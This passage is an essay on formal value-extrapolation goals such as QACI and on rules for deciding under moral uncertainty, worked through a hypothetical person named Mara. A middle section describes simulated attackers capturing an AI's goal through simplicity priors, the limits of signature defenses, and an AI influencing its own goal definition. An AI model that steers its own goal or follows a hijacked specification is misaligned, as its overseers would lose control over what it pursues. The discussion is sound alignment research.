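In both cases the simplicity weights favor whatever has a short description, which may have little to do with what Mara is likely to do. Suppose she will read twenty books in a random order. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ equally likely orders, and specifying one takes about 61 bits. "Alphabetical by author" might take only 10. If we weighted the orders directly, dividing an order's weight by four for each bit of its description, and every other order needed the full 61 bits, the alphabetical order would get about two trillion times as much weight as all the others combined.

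*Morality Isn't Logical* suggests that someone reasoning about a concept such as fairness may be taking a random walk from one conclusion to the next, much like the piece in Tomasik's comparison with Chutes and Ladders. The number of bits needed to describe such a walk doesn't measure how likely Mara is to take it.

A defender could reply that QACI applies simplicity to universes, where it is a reasonable criterion, since scientists prefer simple laws when several fit the data. If the universe weights in the example were our credences, 0.7 would be a sensible estimate of the probability that Mara reaches X. We would have a 2/3 chance of living in universe 1, where she reaches X 90% of the time, and a 1/3 chance of living in universe 2, where she does so 30% of the time.

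Other parts of the formula undermine this interpretation. The formula divides a location's weight by the time the extraction programs take to run. If one of universe 2's three pieces of data took twice as long to extract, perhaps because of how a disk stores it, the product of the L's would fall from 0.02 to 0.01. X's weight would rise from 0.7 to 0.78, even though neither universe had become more likely and Mara's responses had not changed.

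Within a single universe, a future state's weight also falls with the square of the number of time steps it takes to reach. If Mara is equally likely to answer after one week or after four, the one-week answer gets about 16 times as much weight. This gives hasty answers an advantage in a procedure meant to capture careful reflection, although chaining several intervals together may reduce the problem.

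For each pair of extraction programs, Leake and Persson keep only the states with the highest value among those containing the data. Suppose that Mara writes X in ten possible futures with a total probability of 0.6, the most probable of which has a probability of 0.07, and writes Y in a single future with a probability of 0.4. All the answers take equally long. Keeping only the most probable future for each answer gives X 0.07 and Y 0.4, so after rescaling Y gets 85% of the weight, even though Mara is more likely to write X. Other extraction programs may pick out other futures, but they aren't guaranteed to restore X's 60%.

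### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Leake and Persson define K with "some universal turing machine", meaning any machine that can run every program, and don't specify which one. If a different machine made universe 2's tape one digit shorter than universe 1's instead of one digit longer, P(α) would be 0.2 for universe 1 and 0.8 for universe 2. Multiplying by the location weights would give 0.002 and 0.016, or shares of 1/9 and 8/9. X would fall from 0.7 to about 0.37, and the AI would prevent pandemics instead.

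Choosing a machine is like choosing which alternatives count as equal under the principle of indifference, but simplicity priors have a better defense. A translator lets a program written for one machine run on another, so changing machines lengthens every shortest description by at most the length of the translator. With enough data, this fixed difference stops mattering for prediction, because hypotheses that predict badly lose weight without limit. The defense is weaker when the difference is large relative to what the data can settle. Even if the translators in each direction were only 10 bits long, switching machines could change the ratio of two weights by a factor of up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

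QACI's observations are huge and would rule out almost every universe. But two of the remaining universes can match on every bit ever recorded and still differ in how Mara would answer a question that nobody asked her. More recordings of Mara would eliminate some of these universes, but could never include her answer to that question. The choice of machine does no harm if Mara would give the same answer in every universe with much weight, as might happen if ordinary physics were far simpler than any alternative that also fits the observations.

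### When an unintended hypothesis gets the weight

Another problem arises if ordinary physics is simple enough that the whole universe has a short description. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano points out that the best specification of a person may then essentially be that description plus directions to the person, so we would have learned nothing about the person separately from the world.

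Such a program may also locate the wrong thing, such as a simulation of the person run by someone with far greater resources who controls what happens in it. Suppose the inhabitants of some simple universe realize an AI elsewhere will act on Mara's answer. They store an exact copy of her recordings in an easily described place and follow it with their own answer. If the program that finds this copy is ten bits shorter than the shortest program that models Mara herself, it gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much weight under the standard prior, or 99.9% of the total if these are the only two candidates. Further recordings wouldn't help if the inhabitants could copy those too.

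Researchers take this seriously, though it may sound far-fetched. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a proposal for a safe AI design, awarded a $120 prize to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on these questions, for a comment about simulated aliens that have a short description and predict accurately. Christiano thought changing the measure of complexity might solve some of these problems, but he didn't see how to solve them in general.

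Leake and Persson include two defenses. They keep only the matching states closest in time, so that attackers can't take over a location by making their own copy of the data later. They also require a signature on every answer, which is a code calculated from the answer and the question by a function designed to need a lot of computation. People must be able to do this calculation, but the AI and the extraction programs must not. For example, the function could require a quantum computer while the AI runs on ordinary ones.

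A reader complained under the post that it never explains what the signature is for. The signature seems to be there mainly to stop an extraction program from returning a made-up answer instead of one found in the world. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* presents the reasoning behind the mathematics more gradually.

Both defenses have gaps. The rule about time compares states within one universe, so it doesn't exclude a simpler universe where the attackers' copy comes first. Beings able to simulate our world would presumably have the resources to produce the signature too. Leake and Persson worry about "hijacked sims", simulations that an attacker controls. They wonder whether an AI with a utility function over worlds might disregard these because it could affect little from inside them, but they don't know how to arrange this or whether it would help much.

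Orthogonal argues that QACI at least has an easier target than other formal goals. Telling an AI to make diamonds requires a definition of "diamond" that still holds when our understanding of physics changes, whereas QACI only has to pick out strings of data that are causally connected to a person. Checking whether a string matches is easier than checking whether a lump of matter counts as a diamond. However, an attacker's copy can match the string perfectly, so QACI has to use the causal connection to tell the copy from the original.

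The AI could also influence its own goal. In a discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, participants considered whether an AI might affect what the simulated person decides, and so get a goal that is easy to achieve. It couldn't do this if the simulation left out the AI. But one participant warned that a definition may include the AI implicitly if it uses something like a simplicity prior over all programs. Some of those programs simulate worlds that contain the AI, so its choices could affect the definition.

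A commenter on *an argument against indirect normativity* thinks Christiano's approach is on the wrong track, and adds that a distant agent could use blackmail to take control of an AI. But the commenter says that many designs unrelated to indirect normativity are also vulnerable.

### A goal that nobody can calculate

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable because no general method can tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually print the right output. Leake and Persson's K avoids this problem by reducing the weight of slow programs. One could run every program up to some length for some number of steps and know that the rest could add only a small amount. This would be hopeless in practice, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits. The full definition also restricts the extraction programs to those that halt on every input, and no algorithm can identify exactly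 which ones do.

*The formal goal is a pointer* replies that critics who raise such objections misunderstand what the definition is for. An AI doesn't need to calculate its goal, and we don't need to know our own values. The definition only has to point to them, and a sufficiently advanced AI will learn a great deal about human values anyway. Leake and Persson likewise expect their AI to choose an action by guessing the score.

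*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* draws a comparison with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is exactly defined but impossible to find by counting. Mathematicians can still estimate it very accurately using a proven theorem about how primes thin out. Nobody has a comparable theorem about Mara's reflection, so an AI would have to rely on its general understanding of people.

That might be good enough if most of the weight were on universes containing the real Mara. But if attackers had captured most of it, an AI that understood her perfectly would also understand that its goal was to follow the attackers' answer. So the reply answers the objection that the goal is uncomputable only if the capture problem is solved separately.

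### Later work

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed that his design was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not present it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. When later asked to compare it with a newer formulation of his, he said one basic concern was that an AI capable of acquiring power might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition.

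He also explored designs that need much less hypothetical reflection. In *Approval directed agents*, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur still has to predict a hypothetical judgment, but only about one action at a time, and nobody has to simulate Hugh for centuries. An overseer who saw bad ratings could also correct them along the way, which isn't possible once an AI pursues a fixed formula.

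In 2023 Orthogonal called QACI its best candidate for a formal goal and treated designing an AI to pursue such a goal as a separate task. Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details, but they left the computationally demanding function for signatures unspecified and marked their rule for combining scoring functions as tentative.

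## From weights to a decision

Suppose Mara's final endpoint weights are 0.575 for X (preventing suffering), 0.275 for Y (humanity's survival) and 0.15 for Z (her old view). She now has to choose between leaving her job to work against factory farming (option a), leaving it to work on preventing pandemics (b), and keeping it and giving part of her pay to both causes (c). The table shows how good each option is by each endpoint's standards, on a scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best.

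| Option | X | Y | Z | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: work against factory farming | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.575 |
| b: work on preventing pandemics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.275 |
| c: keep her job and give to both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.745 |

The last column averages each option's values using the endpoint weights. For c, this gives

(0.575 × 0.7) + (0.275 × 0.7) + (0.15 × 1) = 0.745

Mara will choose c if she maximizes weighted value, but a if she follows the endpoint with the most weight. If she draws an endpoint by lottery and does what it ranks first, she has a 57.5% chance of choosing a, 27.5% of choosing b and 15% of choosing c. She could also use a threshold rule and act on an option only if the endpoints that rank it first have a combined weight of at least 0.6. No option meets this threshold, so she waits, although the rule doesn't take into account how good waiting is.

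The lottery gives every endpoint a chance, but option c is better by the standards of all three. The lottery is worth (0.575 × 1) + (0.15 × 0.7) = 0.68 by the standards of X, 0.38 by those of Y, and 0.15 by those of Z.

### How good a compromise has to be

In their 2020 book *Moral uncertainty*, the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which is the weighted-value rule with credences in moral theories as the weights. They defend it partly because it allows compromise. For example, Rebecca is evenly split between the view that a good life is one of pleasure and the view that it is one of self-realization. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of pure study, or a life with one fewer cocktail than the first and one fewer morning of contemplation than the second. The third life seems the sensible choice, but a rule that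 always follows one theory or the other can never recommend it, because neither theory ranks it first.

A compromise this good also makes the weights less important. If Mara's endpoints had equal weights, a and b would each be worth 1/3 and c would be worth 0.8. For any weights, c is worth

0.7 + 0.3 × w(Z)

so a can beat it only if X has a weight above 0.7, and b only if Y does. None of the six models of Mara's reflection in the worked example gave either endpoint that much, so c wins under all of them, including the one that put Y ahead of X. If Mara hears both arguments, a overtakes c only when the argument about pain comes first more than about 85% of the time.

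The choice of measure matters again if the compromise is mediocre. If c were worth only 0.4 by the standards of X and Y, its weighted value would be 0.49, and a would win with 0.575. Under equal weights, c would still win, by 0.6 to 1/3. At the original weights, X and Y must both value c above 0.5 for it to come first. Mara may therefore gain more from improving c, perhaps by finding a charity that both endpoints rate highly, than from estimating her weights more precisely. But some choices have no good middle option. For example, splitting money between two causes may give each too little to achieve anything.

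### The case for following one theory

Following the endpoint with the most weight resembles "my favorite theory", the rule of acting on the moral theory one finds most credible. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) argues that this rule leads to consistent choices over time and never requires comparing amounts of value between theories. The rule also fits how many people approach ethics, since they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly.

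One objection is that the rule depends on how we divide theories. Suppose X turns out to be three endpoints that differ only in how they compare brief agony with long discomfort, each with a third of X's weight, or about 0.19. The weighted values don't change, but Y becomes the heaviest endpoint, so under the rule Mara should work on pandemics, even though 57.5% of the weight still favors working against factory farming.

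Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply with the case of Tracy, who has a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions differ in rare cases, so they count as separate theories, and Tracy must follow utilitarianism even when it conflicts with all 98. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, answers that if those versions clearly belong together, there must be a better way to group theories, and the rule could use it. That is fair, but someone would still have to specify the better grouping. Endpoints are especially easy to divide because each is a complete set of values, so any small difference makes a new one.

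The *different-stakes objection* is that the rule ignores how much is at stake according to each theory. Suppose you have a credence of 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another. A bold option is worth 5 according to the first and 1 according to the second, while a safe option is worth 4 according to both. My favorite theory recommends the bold option, which is better than the safe one by 1 if the first theory is right but worse by 3 if the second is. Yet the safe option has an expected value of 4, while the bold option has an expected value of (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4. Mara runs a similar risk if she chooses a over c, because she gains 0.3 by the standards of X but loses 0.7 by those of Y and 1 by those of Z.

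Gustafsson replies that this objection assumes we can compare the theories' units. A loss of 3 outweighs a gain of 1 only if a unit is the same amount of value in both theories, and moral theories seldom include a way to compare their units with those of other theories. Without one, we can't say that more is at stake on the second theory, only that the two conflict and that the first is more credible.

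### Why the endpoints need a common scale

Mara's weighted values depend on the same assumption. If we multiply all of Y's values by ten, b is worth 10 by the standards of Y and c is worth 7. Their weighted values become

b: 0.275 × 10 = 2.75

c: (0.575 × 0.7) + (0.275 × 7) + (0.15 × 1) ≈ 2.48

Option a stays at 0.575, so Mara should now work on preventing pandemics.

We can't tell from anything about Mara at Y whether to multiply Y's values. On either scale, she ranks the three options in the same order and is indifferent between c and a gamble with a 70% chance of b and a 30% chance of a. Her endpoint weights don't change either, because the same reflection paths lead to Y with the same probabilities. Adding a constant to all of Y's values wouldn't change the decision, because it would raise every option equally, but multiplying them can.

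Weights and units affect the result only through their product. Multiplying Y's values by ten has the same effect on the decision as raising its weight from 27.5% to about 79%. Option c remains the best option if Y's values are multiplied by anything up to about 6.7, but doubling X's values puts a ahead. A precise measure over paths is therefore of limited use if we don't know the units to within a factor of two.

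A natural way to find the exchange rate is to look for something that both endpoints value equally. At Y, Mara still thinks cruelty to animals is bad but ranks preventing it far below humanity's survival. We could say that she cares as much about pain as she would at X and much more about survival, or that she cares as much about survival as she would at X and much less about pain. Both descriptions fit her choices, but they imply different exchange rates.

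MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show that the same difficulty arises for two theories as similar as utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Both agree that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, but if we use the value of saving one person as a common unit, the exchange rate between the theories depends on whom we save. Suppose a drug gives each person nine more years, and the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. For 16-year-olds, saving one more person is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. For 64-year-olds, it is worth 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

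Tarsney (2018) is more optimistic. In *Intertheoretic value comparison*, he argues that we can often precisely compare theories that share enough principles, so the difficulty of comparing very different theories doesn't rule out weighing theories against each other in general. This might help if Mara's endpoints were several views about how to count animal pain, but it is less clear that X and Y have enough in common.

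Intuitions can also suggest rough limits. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to fight extreme poverty. They estimate that saving a child's life costs about $3,200. Most people would think it wrong to refuse to spend that much for a one in ten chance of saving a drowning child, but are less sure when the chance is one in a hundred. This suggests that failing to give if Singer is right is at least ten times as serious as giving needlessly if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as serious. A credence of 10% in his view would then be enough to require giving, while one below 1% might not be. An estimate this rough would not settle Mara's choice, because changing the size of Y's unit by a factor of ten can change whether b wins.

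Even a universal scale of moral value wouldn't settle how to divide credence between theories that differ only in how much value they assign. Gustafsson imagines two versions of utilitarianism that recommend the same choices, but one assigns larger amounts of value throughout. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favor either version, so any division of credence between them seems arbitrary. Counting paths of reflection doesn't settle this either, because a simulation of Mara would behave identically whichever version of Y she had reached.

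### Rules that do without comparisons

If there is no true exchange rate, Mara could adopt a convention. Her original table already uses one, because it gives every endpoint's best option a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind to treat moral theories equally. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that it gives too much influence to theories that put nearly every option at one extreme or the other. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 1% in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony. If we match the best and worst of all possible options, a lie is as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second, so Sophie mustn't lie even to a murderer looking for her family.

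They prefer to give every theory the same *variance*, a measure of how widely its values are spread around their average, and argue that this gives equally credible theories equal influence. When a theory only ranks the options, they use the *Borda rule* from voting theory, which scores each option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. The table applies these conventions to Mara's case. Scores are comparable only within a row.

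| Convention | a | b | c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option 1, worst 0 | 0.575 | 0.275 | 0.745 | c |
| Same, with Y's values multiplied by ten | 0.575 | 2.75 | 2.48 | b |
| Equal variance | 1.37 | 0.66 | 1.74 | c |
| Borda rule | 0.45 | −0.75 | 0.30 | a |

The Borda rule chooses a because a ranking doesn't show that c is nearly as good as the favorite at both X and Y. Its choice can also depend on how we count options. Suppose Mara could do equally good work on pandemics at any of three organizations. If we count these as three options, c beats a by 1.2 to 1.05, although she has gained no new kind of choice.

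MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord solve this problem with a measure over options that divides b's original share among its three versions. Equal variance needs such a measure too. Mara already had to choose a measure over paths, and she would now have to choose another over her options.

Gustafsson has since turned against my favorite theory for a reason that also applies to these conventions. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories and expect to hear an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. If it favors the first, you will face the choice between the bold option and the safe one. If it favors the second, you will face the same choice with the theories' values swapped. My favorite theory recommends the bold option both times. If the first theory is right, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favoring it, so always being bold is worth

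(0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4

by that theory's standards, while always being safe is worth 4. The same is true of the second theory. You therefore expect to do worse whichever theory is right, and we can show this without comparing their units. The conventions fail in the same way when they consider only the options currently available, because with two options they always side with the more credible theory. Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected value with a fixed exchange rate might still be the best approach, even if the rate is arbitrary.

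### A threshold of 0.6

A threshold also avoids exchange rates, but a small change in the weights can reverse its result. Only X ranks option a first, so a fails a threshold of 0.6 when X has a weight of 0.575. In the worked example, splitting the argument about pain into two wordings raised X's weight to 0.65, so a would pass and she would leave her job because of how someone divided up the reading material. The same split barely changes the weighted value of option c, from 0.745 to 0.74, and c remains the best option. Yudkowsky's bar for acting would be harder to pass this way, because it has no fixed number and also depends on how strongly people object.

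One remedy is to require an option to pass under every reasonable measure. Option a would then fail, since X has a weight of only 1/3 when all endpoints count equally. Another is to consider whether an option is acceptable at an endpoint, instead of whether it ranks first there. If an option is acceptable when it is at least 70% of the way from an endpoint's worst option to its best, c is acceptable at all three endpoints and passes whatever the weights are. But adding a terrible option d can make other options acceptable. If d is worth −9 at every endpoint, even an option worth 0 is 90% of the way from worst to best, so a, b and c all pass.

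Thresholds can also make Mara switch plans endlessly. Suppose three endpoints have equal weights, and her options are ranked a, b, c at the first; b, c, a at the second; and c, a, b at the third. Then a ranks above b at two of the three endpoints, b ranks above c at two, and c ranks above a at two. If she switches whenever another plan ranks higher at endpoints with at least 0.6 of the weight, she will never stop switching, and if each switch costs money, she will keep losing it. Gustafsson notes that requiring a larger majority makes such cycles rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

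### When the weights are frequencies

The main argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness is that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine someone deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person, and it would be strange if her decision depended on which.

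This argument assumes there is something to be right or wrong about. If Mara's values are under-defined, her weights are only frequencies. A weighted average is then one way of dividing influence among the people she might have become, rather than an estimate of how good an option is. Following the endpoint with the most weight is also less appealing, because the values Mara would reach most often may not be the ones she finds most convincing now.

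Whether the weights are credences or frequencies also affects how Mara should respond to new information. Suppose X and Y each have a weight of 0.5, and a better simulation will soon raise one of these weights to 0.75. She will choose between the first two options in the table if X's weight rises, and between the last two if Y's does.

| Result of the simulation | Option | By X's standards | By Y's standards |
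|---|---|---|---|
| X rises to 0.75 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| X rises to 0.75 | Down | 2 | 6 |
| Y rises to 0.75 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Y rises to 0.75 | Down | 6 | 2 |

With the new weights, going up always has a weighted value of (0.75 × 5) + (0.25 × 1) = 4, and going down has a weighted value of 3. If the weights are credences, always going up is a good plan. If X is right, the news has a 0.75 chance of favoring X, so by X's standards always going up is worth 4 and always going down is worth 3.

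If the weights are only frequencies, neither endpoint is right and the news is just as likely to favor one as the other. By the standards of X, always going up is worth (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 1) = 3, and always going down is worth (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 6) = 4. The figures for Y are the same. Gustafsson uses this case to argue against the second calculation for credences, but it seems correct for frequencies. Mara would then do better, by the standards of both endpoints, to commit to going down whatever the simulation finds. This does not apply if she is actually going to reflect, because her weights are then credences about what she will come to value, and the news is evidence about which endpoint she will reach.

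The weights could also be shares of a real population, with 57.5% of people ending at X, 27.5% at Y and 15% at Z. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If Mara ignores Y, she wrongs nobody, because the version of her who would have held those values never exists. But in a real population, the 27.5% who end at Y could reasonably complain about having no influence. Their complaint is a reason to use a lottery or a high threshold in politics, and it doesn't apply to Mara's own life. Real people can also misstate their rankings to get a better result, and the Borda rule is especially easy to manipulate like this.
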